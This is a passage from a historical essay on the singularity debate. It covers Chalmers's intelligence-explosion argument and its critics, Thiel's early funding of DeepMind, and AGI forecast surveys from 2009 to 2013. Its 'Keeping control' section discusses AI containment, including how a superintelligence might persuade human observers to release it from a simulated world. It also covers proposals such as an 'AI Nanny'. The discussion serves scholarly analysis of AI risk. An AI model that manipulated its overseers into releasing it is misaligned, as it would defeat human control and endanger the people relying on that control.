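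With steady gains, a hundredfold increase takes only 49 generations. Chalmers therefore needed the thesis to hold only for long enough, and only for one kind of machine that people can build. Faster machines could shorten the wait. If the first generation takes two years and each machine works twice as fast as the one before, the next generations take one year, six months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually stop this acceleration, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human brains were near those limits.

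Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit, as in the last row. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as having a minimum size, which rules out such a series. He was right about the logic, but McDermott could accept the definition and still deny that machines will keep taking steps of that size.

McDermott also argued that no method can be extended indefinitely. Chalmers answered that the third premise does not rely on a single method, since more intelligent machines would find new ones. Even if intelligence did level off, he argued, faster and more numerous machines might have much the same effect. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did in five years. He wrote that it would be at least as far above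 us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice.

Chalmers published a parallel suggested by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Because training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. Chalmers thought that designing AI might differ from teaching on both points. Still, the parallel has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an explosion likely.

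Chalmers's positive evidence for proportionality was slight. He wrote that Alan Turing and an average human differed relatively little in design ability, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Turing's computers could not design anything, so the example does not show a designer producing a better designer, which the thesis requires.

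Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving at the old rate only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people.

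The chip figures can support either side. Research became harder, but extra effort made up for it for more than forty years, and copies of AI researchers would add a great deal more effort. Thorstad answers that the problem itself gets harder, whoever works on it, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. His evidence is good reason to doubt that gains would stay proportionate for ever, but it is less decisive about the 49 generations in the example. Neither he nor Chalmers had measurements of how returns change when machines do the designing.

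None of the 26 commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this "a mild disappointment", because he suspected that his argument's success depended largely on that thesis.

### Whether intelligence is one measurable thing

The table treats ability as a quantity that can be multiplied. IQ scores can't be, because they rank people against one another, and someone with an IQ of 160 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 80. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another. On a scale that adds one point for every doubling, for example, the 117-fold gain is a rise of about seven points. He therefore required a scale that matches our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are, but did not supply one.

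Thorstad's evidence has the same problem. He cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess and Go programs. But these ratings are logarithmic. In chess, a lead of 400 points means that a player should score about ten times as much as the opponent, so if a program's rating rises steadily by 400 points a decade, its advantage grows exponentially, multiplying by ten each decade.

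Chalmers avoided the problem by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He argued that if some ability, such as programming, increases in step with the ability to create systems that have it, that ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. He summed this up as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities. This version makes it easier to see that machines might become enormously better at programming without becoming much wiser or better at making peace. Chalmers considered it an open question how far such abilities rise together.

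Several commentators thought that Chalmers had still left out something essential. Daniel Dennett, one of the symposium's most prominent philosophers, argued that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would matter a great deal. But this reply gives no reason to think that the quantity would grow in proportion to design ability.

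Greenfield (2012), a neuroscientist, offered what she called "reality checks" and thought that intelligence required understanding. Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, emphasised having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn emphasised culture. Chalmers gave them much the same answer. He said that builders could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, and that anyone who prefers to speak of understanding can substitute that word for "intelligence" throughout. The answer is logically sound, but in practice it makes the task larger and possibly slower, since a machine that has to learn from a body and a society cannot learn much faster than they change, unless its builders simulate the body and society too.

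Robin Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, and culture was developing too, so people would eventually reach the level of AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three hundred years, which might produce something like AI+ but nothing as far above us as we are above mice.

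### Keeping control

Chalmers was less confident about how to make the outcome good. He thought much depended on a disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that a perfectly rational mind could want anything at all, and Yudkowsky and Omohundro assumed this was true of machines. Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

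Chalmers preferred to begin with copies or enhancements of human minds, whose faults we at least understand. Otherwise, he wanted designers to give machines human-friendly values and make the early ones unwilling to build successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. He thought Yudkowsky's ideal of an AI with provably good values was worth aiming for, but that it was optimistic to expect the first very capable AI to be developed that way.

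By the time he published the paper, Chalmers had also concluded that the leak-proof simulated world he described in his talk was impossible. A simulated world is useless unless people observe it, and anything they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could work out how to persuade them to release it, much as Vinge's prisoner could with his slow-witted jailers. To prevent this, people would have to keep information about themselves out of the simulation, but even its design might reveal something. Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be easier to contain.

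In the symposium, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people should never release such a machine, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers disagreed because somebody would probably build an unconfined one eventually, and it would be better if the first were benign. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine slightly more intelligent than people that would stop anyone from building another until the risks were better understood. Chalmers doubted that it could keep up, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, and a more capable ordinary AI would probably exist by the time it was ready.

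Hanson thought that law and contracts could manage relations between people and machines, as they do between old and young. Chalmers replied that the old have something to offer the young, whereas people might have little to offer a far more powerful machine. He mentioned what had happened to indigenous peoples when invaders arrived. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher, raised a difficulty for all these plans. He cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk, because understanding requires a shared way of life. He asked how much harder it would be to understand an AI+.

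### What the talk changed

By Chalmers's rough count, four of the 26 commentaries held that a singularity was likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. His count leaves out one that dealt only with consciousness. The journal had chosen whom to invite, so these numbers are weak evidence of opinion among philosophers in general. Only one of the nine academic philosophers, Selmer Bringsjord, was wholly sceptical, but six of the nine wrote mainly about consciousness, personal identity or theology.

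Bringsjord was also one of the few critics who did what Chalmers had hoped for. He used the theory of computation to argue that an ordinary computer could never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, so the series must stop before AI++. Chalmers replied that a superintelligence need not belong to a higher class. If human brains compute in the ordinary sense, mice and Einstein already belong to the same class, and there is no sign that Einstein was near the top of it.

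Chalmers had numbered his premises so that people who rejected the conclusion would have to say where they disagreed. He judged this "partially successful", because only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics discussed his arguments in detail. Dennett and McDermott also thought people should worry about other things, such as dependence on the internet, environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, leaving millions free to think about the environment.

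A second collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013), appeared soon afterwards from the academic press Springer. It gathered essays on intelligence explosions, brain emulation and human enhancement. On the book's web page, Eden and colleagues wrote that a flood of speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the subject's scientific rigour. They tried to address this by printing short replies after most chapters. The contents listed in *The Singularity Hypothesis* include Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", with replies from Vinge and Kurzweil, and a chapter by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, with a reply from Colin Allen, who works on machine ethics. The Asilomar panel's interim report is in the part called "Skepticism".

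Ten of the book's twenty chapters have at least one author who had spoken at a Singularity Summit, but none of those ten is in the sceptical part. The editors thus drew much of the academic case for the singularity from Summit speakers, but had to look elsewhere for the case against it. An online review, *Singularity Hypotheses*, found the papers "of widely varying quality". The reviewer was most interested in a chapter by Richard Loosemore and Goertzel, who argued that nothing was likely to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. The reviewer thought they had underestimated how much slow experiments would hold it back, since even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist must wait for a reaction to finish.

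Chalmers shares the credit for bringing the subject into universities. Bostrom had been publishing on it since 1998, and Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Chalmers's central argument came from Good. But his invitation to the Summit led fairly directly to the paper, and the paper to the symposium. Chalmers had a reputation to lose and no position at the Singularity Institute to defend, and his paper set out the argument in steps, so that a critic could reject a particular one.

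Critics continued to use Chalmers's version of the argument. Uziel Awret, who had put together the journal's special issues, reprinted the paper in 2016 in a book also called *The Singularity*. In 2024, Thorstad argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Philosophical Studies* and treated Chalmers and Bostrom as its leading philosophical defenders. His objection to Chalmers targeted the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers had identified in 2010 as the most promising assumption to attack.

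## DeepMind's founders and Peter Thiel at the 2010 Summit

Demis Hassabis spoke at the Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, ten months after Chalmers's talk, but he had come mainly to raise money for a company he wanted to start to build AGI. He hoped to win over Peter Thiel, who had co-founded the Summit and also gave money to the Singularity Institute. Thiel invested, and the company, DeepMind, became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. People still disagree about whether its early funding made AI safer or more dangerous.

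### Why Thiel wanted the singularity sooner

At the 2007 Summit, Thiel had argued that the only real choice was to bet that the singularity would succeed. He joked that someone who correctly predicts the end of the world will "still not make a lot of money" (Axios, *How to invest in the singularity*, 2017).

The joke contains a serious point about investors. Suppose one of them thinks very capable AI is equally likely to make everyone rich or kill everyone. If it kills everyone, he loses everything whether or not he owned shares, so only the good outcome affects what he should buy. He can therefore invest in a technology he considers extremely dangerous, as long as he believes his money will not change the odds.

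At the 2009 Summit in New York, Thiel listed some common fears and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones they shared. The New Atlantis estimated that 10 per cent worried about robots killing humans, 15 per cent about a totalitarian state with new technology and 30 per cent about runaway biotechnology. Another 30 per cent, amid laughter and applause, worried that the singularity would take too long. Thiel said this might be the most dangerous possibility.

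Thiel reasoned that every loan is a claim on the future, and that borrowers can repay only if the economy grows as expected. He therefore saw the recent financial crisis as a technology crisis, in which people had borrowed against progress that never came. Ari Schulman, who was covering the Summit, asked him what would happen when growth reached its limits. Thiel said people would have to deal with that when it came.

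This is an argument for new technology in general, and it doesn't show that AGI in particular should come sooner. It also doesn't account for the possibility that hurrying would leave less time to make AGI safe, which was the Singularity Institute's main concern. Later in the same Summit, Thiel and Yudkowsky sat on a panel and both talked about saving the world, Yudkowsky from a badly designed AI and Thiel from stagnation.

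### What Hassabis and Legg said on stage

Hassabis was 34. He had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander who studied the theory of machine intelligence. Their third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis from school.

Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), traces the idea for DeepMind to a lecture Legg gave in 2009, the year before the Summit. In the podcast interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, he told Ferriss that Legg predicted superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and said it might threaten humanity. When somebody asked how to stop it, Legg repeated the question, almost giggling. Mallaby thought he laughed because people find their own annihilation too absurd to contemplate.

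In his Summit talk, Hassabis rejected two ways of building AGI. One was to write down all the rules a thinking machine would need, which he believed had failed because the mind is too subtle to describe that way. The other was to copy the brain's wiring, as projects such as Blue Brain were trying to do. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, reports that Hassabis compared this to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by opening a computer and watching the transistors.

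Hassabis proposed copying the brain's methods instead. Recent studies suggested that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general lessons from them, and he thought AI programs should do something similar. *Singularity Summit speech by Demis Hassabis* (2010), a viewer's summary, describes his approach as a middle way that combined neuroscience with machine learning. DeepMind later used this kind of replay in programs that taught themselves to play video games. The company's name first appeared in public in the corner of his opening slide.

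Legg talked about how to measure intelligence. He and his former doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had defined it as the ability to do well in many different environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Intelligence of a program = sum over all environments of (2^−(length in bits of the environment's shortest description) × the program's expected score there)

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate this sum exactly, so Legg had designed a test that estimates it by running a program in more than a thousand sample environments. *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an attendee's blog post, called Legg's talk the most interesting of the Summit, but noted that he had not specified the set of environments, which he said would take a 50-page paper.

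Chalmers had needed a scale of intelligence but did not have one. Legg's scale is a serious candidate, though its results depend on the language used to write the descriptions. The attendee also saw a danger that somebody with enough computing power could use the test to breed programs, keeping the highest scorers each time, and might end up with a superhuman intelligence that was almost certainly unfriendly.

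### The chessboard and the investment

Hodson calls Hassabis's lecture "an alibi". Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Hodson writes that Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular, but points out that Thiel believed in AGI even more fervently than Hassabis did. Few other investors took the subject seriously. In McDowell (2026), a report of a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis recalls that when he told venture capitalists he planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, "people were quite confused".

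Hassabis got a minute with Thiel at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house. About a hundred guests had attended a party there to launch the 2007 Summit, according to Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and there was a chessboard in the living room.

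Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, which players usually value equally. A bishop can cross the whole board but stays on squares of one colour, while a knight moves only a short way but can reach any square. He said the best players understood each piece's particular strengths. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

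Accounts differ on how easy the decision to invest was. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel made it at their first meeting, although he had never invested outside the United States and had to be convinced that London was a sensible place for the company. Mallaby gives more of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. He writes that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, the other partners objected to London, and Nosek insisted on the deal and offered to fly there for board meetings. Both accounts could be true if Thiel liked the idea at once but Nosek had to persuade the firm.

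The published figures for the investment mostly agree. Hodson writes that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Metz and colleagues write that Thiel and his firm together invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. That conversion implies about $1.61 to the pound, close to the rate in late 2010, so both articles are describing the same money. At that rate, the full £2 million was about $3.2 million.

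Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund paid $2 million at a valuation of $4 million and got half the company. The $2 million is probably the £1.4 million, converted to dollars and rounded down. The half share is more doubtful, because if £1.4 million bought half the company and the other investors paid the same price, the whole £2 million would have bought about 70 per cent, leaving the founders with an unusually small share. If the $4 million was instead DeepMind's value before the investment, Founders Fund would have received a little under a third.

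Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said that his fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds, but not the first, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He wrote this on an online forum to correct one of the writers who name him as an original backer.

*Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with it, but considered it too expensive and too mainstream by late 2012. His partners kept asking what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question missed the point because AGI would transform every product. Founders Fund pulled out of leading the third round at the last minute but still put some money into it.

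### Google's purchase and the ethics board

By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI the company built. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million, or $600 million according to Hodson. Hodson adds that Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent.

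Hodson also revealed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies had signed before the sale. An anonymous source told him that it gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, with solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on the board, so it sounds less independent than the one they had demanded. The members' names were secret, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

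The founders had won promises that few start-ups would have asked for, but the promises gave them little lasting control. The board first met on 14 August 2015, about nineteen months after the sale, and seems never to have met again. Despite the ban on military work, DeepMind employees circulated a letter in 2024 protesting the company's involvement in military contracts.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

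Thiel also connected Hassabis with Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX. The two met about two years after the Summit, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not considered that danger, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

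Musk boasted about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which may have helped bring about the sale to Google. He then tried and failed to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014. In July 2015, at Musk's birthday party, he and Page argued late into the night about whether AI would destroy humanity. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines and called Musk a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life-forms. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran a programme for new companies. Their discussions led to the founding of OpenAI at the end of the year.

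The first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, intended to keep AGI under careful control, took place during this period in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, who later sat on the board of DeepMind's competitor OpenAI. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them "to double-cross him".

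In 2021, about fifteen people left OpenAI to found Anthropic, because they thought it had become too commercial.

### Safer laboratories or a faster race

The case for the 2010 meeting is that somebody was going to try to build AGI, and it was better for people who took the danger seriously to be among the first. All three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky. Suleyman told *The New York Times* that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides" of these technologies, not to stop or pause them. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was never really one of the singularity enthusiasts, but hoped to gather the best scientists in a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb, so that they could proceed carefully without rivals.

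That plan is a good reason to fund a cautious laboratory early only if others stay out. OpenAI ended the plan within about five years of DeepMind's founding. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, companies that had been cautious about releasing new models lost much of their reason to wait. A few months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* calls it a paradox that Hassabis tried to prevent the race and became one of its central figures.

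Critics therefore argue that the warnings sped up the development they warned about. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis alarmed him, and he helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what Google would do with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders wanted tighter controls than OpenAI had. Both groups had safety reasons for starting a laboratory, but the new laboratories increased competition. If the critics are right, Thiel's investor is wrong in this case to assume that his money will not change the odds.

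But companies had other reasons to compete. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid to hire the three, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hinton's result did not depend on the Summits, and it convinced large companies that AI researchers were worth enormous sums. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. His reviewer on LessWrong is unconvinced, because much of the book's evidence points to the choices of Musk and Altman. The auction is good evidence that there would have been a commercial race anyway, but it is much less clear whether several companies would have been racing specifically towards AGI by 2015.

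### Whether DeepMind would have found money anyway

In 2010 DeepMind had few alternatives to Thiel. Before him, the financier David Gammon had come closest to investing. He told Mallaby that AGI had a "deeply religious aspect". AI programs could not yet reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Founders Fund also unusually let a partner with strong convictions invest without a vote, so Nosek could support a company that most firms would have voted down. In Mallaby's view, Hassabis would happily have built AGI at a university, but could not do it there.

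On the other hand, about £600,000 of the first £2 million came from other people, though some of them may have invested because Thiel did. Two years later, after Hinton's result, money was much easier to raise. Without Thiel, Hassabis and Legg would probably have started later or on a smaller scale rather than given up. But a delay could have mattered a great deal, because DeepMind used those years to hire researchers and build the game-playing system that caught Page's attention. Without that head start, its founders might have joined Google as ordinary employees, unable to demand an ethics board.

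## Expert surveys taken at conferences, 2009 to 2013

When Hassabis was looking for investors in 2010, few people had asked AI researchers when they expected AGI. Those who did mostly asked at conferences, because the organisers had attendees' addresses and attendees had time to fill in a form. Later articles quoted dates from three such surveys, taken between 2009 and 2013, as expert opinion.

### Washington, March 2009

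The AGI conferences are for researchers who work directly towards AGI, a small part of the AI field. At the 2009 meeting, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees. Six were doctoral students, one was a patent attorney, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) described the results for readers of *h+ Magazine* before the academic paper came out.

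Researchers asked attendees at the AGI-09 conference when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a child of about nine, doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing people altogether. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median estimates for passing the Turing test were a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The median dates for a 50 per cent chance of reaching the next two milestones were 2030 for the child's level and 2045 for Nobel-level science.

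The attendees disagreed about the order of the first three milestones. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test must also imitate human irrationality. Another thought that better language processing might let a program pass a nine-year-old's exam without being as intelligent as the child. If they were right, "human-level AI" may not arrive on any single date.

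The 21 experts disagreed even more about the danger. Four put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity above 60 per cent, whether the first machine to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company. Most of the others thought the risk depended on who built it.

Goertzel and colleagues concluded that it was no longer a fringe belief that AGI was "just around the corner". They said their results broadly agreed with a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, but the Dartmouth count, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) later published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, does not match them very well. Of 123 people, 23 thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, 50 thought it would take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. Part of the gap may come from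 the wording, since "every aspect" is a strict standard. But the Dartmouth audience also included many prominent researchers who did not work on AGI, whereas the people in Washington had come because they worked on it.

### Oxford, January 2011

The FHI held the Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford in January 2011, and the organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire on the third day. They got 35 back, a response rate of about 41 per cent. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defines human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2028, 50 per cent by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2150.

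Individual answers varied widely around these medians. The years respondents gave for even odds ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that such a machine was impossible. When asked about the consequences, the group as a whole gave most weight to "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Many individuals gave a lot of weight to both, so the result did not simply reflect a split between optimists and pessimists.

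The participants estimated the chance that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Their median estimate was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won within a month of the survey. One result isn't enough to judge whether the estimate was good, but nobody would be able to check the other forecasts for decades.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because some participants had come in groups and presumably shared opinions. Five forms from colleagues in one laboratory, for example, may contain little more information than one. Sandberg announced the results on his blog under a lighter title, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011).

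### Four groups, 2012 and 2013

The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach people who did not attend such meetings. They invited about 550 people in four groups to fill in an online form:

- Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of large claims about AI.
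- Participants in two conferences on AGI and its risks, held together in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other.
- Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all of whom were published researchers.
- The 100 living authors with the most citations in AI.

The form asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It avoided words such as "AGI" and "singularity", which would have associated it with a particular camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, the last of which the form described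 as an "existential catastrophe".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
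| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

The years are medians, but the outcome figures are means, which a few extreme answers can raise. If nine people put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the tenth puts it at 95, the mean is 14 per cent. Müller and Bostrom added the last two figures in the bottom row and wrote that "the experts say the probability is 31%" that the outcome will be bad or extremely bad. That figure is an average of widely differing opinions, so a typical respondent may not have believed it.

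The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50 per cent chance and 28, about a sixth of all replies, for the 90 per cent chance. If "never" had counted as the latest possible answer, the combined median for the 90 per cent chance would probably have been later than 2075.

### Who came and who replied

The results of a survey like this depend on who is on the list and who decides to reply. The AGI conferences had the highest response rate of the four groups, so their figures best represent the views of the people on their list. But those people had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI, and a high response rate doesn't correct for that.

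The attendees differed surprisingly little from the most-cited authors about when machines would reach the human level. Their median dates were ten years earlier for an even chance and five years earlier for a 90 per cent chance. They differed much more about what would happen next. The AGI attendees gave a median probability of 90 per cent that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within thirty years of reaching the human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50 per cent. The attendees also assigned more probability to an "extremely bad" outcome (24 per cent against 8) and to an "extremely good" one (28 per cent against 20). People who go to AGI conferences therefore seem to differ from leading AI researchers mainly in expecting the machines to have extreme effects, whether good or bad.

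Because the AGI attendees replied so readily, they supplied 42 per cent of the answers and strongly influenced the combined figures. The combined even-odds year was 2040, the same as theirs and ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. If each group had counted equally, the share for bad and extremely bad outcomes would have been about 28 per cent instead of 31. People copying the results have sometimes mixed up the groups. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists the medians of all four groups together, 2022, 2040 and 2075, as those of the 100 most-cited authors, whose own medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Bostrom kept the groups separate on a slide in his conference talk *The Road Ahead*.

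Müller and Bostrom described the gap over outcomes as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which is odd because they had also written that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. The two groups that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at about 35 per cent had attended conferences that Müller, Bostrom or both had organised or hosted, while the two that put it at about 20 per cent had not. The conferences may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to attend.

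Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s and had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to reply. He called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time", and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence ignored "the failure of all work in AI". If many sceptics stayed silent for the same reasons, the published dates are earlier than they would have been had everyone replied. The invitation to the most-cited authors may have deterred more sceptics by saying that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, though it also urged people to reply "especially" if they thought the exercise futile.

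Most of the people surveyed had not replied. To check whether they expected later dates, the researchers wrote personally to 28 of them. They got three answers and found no sign that the non-respondents expected later dates. But three answers are very few, and the other 25 people did not reply even when pressed, so the test had much the same weakness as the survey.

With so few replies, the survey leaves the views of the whole group uncertain. Suppose all 29 of the most-cited authors who replied named a year, and 15 of them gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050. If none of the 71 who didn't reply agreed, the share for the whole hundred would be 15 per cent. If all of them agreed, it would be 86 per cent. For the Greek association, the same calculation gives a range from 5 to 95 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but a moderate difference would matter too. If those who didn't reply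 were half as likely as the others to expect human-level AI by 2050, the share would be about a third. The survey can support the claim that a number of leading researchers took human-level AI by mid-century seriously, but not that most of them did.

Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to "gauge the perception" of the future rather than obtain well-founded predictions. MIRI also acknowledged a significant sampling bias in several earlier surveys, whose participants were disproportionately enthusiasts, even though the early predicted dates helped its cause.

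### Armstrong's study of old predictions

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the FHI, wanted to know whether expectations like those in the surveys were worth anything. With Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, he studied 257 predictions about AI that two of the institute's researchers had collected, the earliest from the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012), they found that 95 of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each of these to a single year.

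Armstrong and Sotala first gave reasons to expect poor predictions. Experts judge best when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody had built an AGI, so people predicting one had no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which needs only enough work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, such as making a video game. But as an example of insight, Armstrong (2012) asked in his Summit talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, whether anyone could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from the nineteenth century. He complained that many predictors treated AI as grind, because they worked out when computers would match the brain's speed and assumed that the software would follow.

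Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations for bad predictions. The first is that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of it, so they rejected this explanation. The second is that people always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, which is near enough to justify the work but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. The evidence fit this explanation better. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

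Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) repeated this conclusion to the institute's supporters, but the conclusion was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Good and Rodney Brooks each appeared in both the supposed expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

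Armstrong then counted again, using a proper division by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes his results:

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

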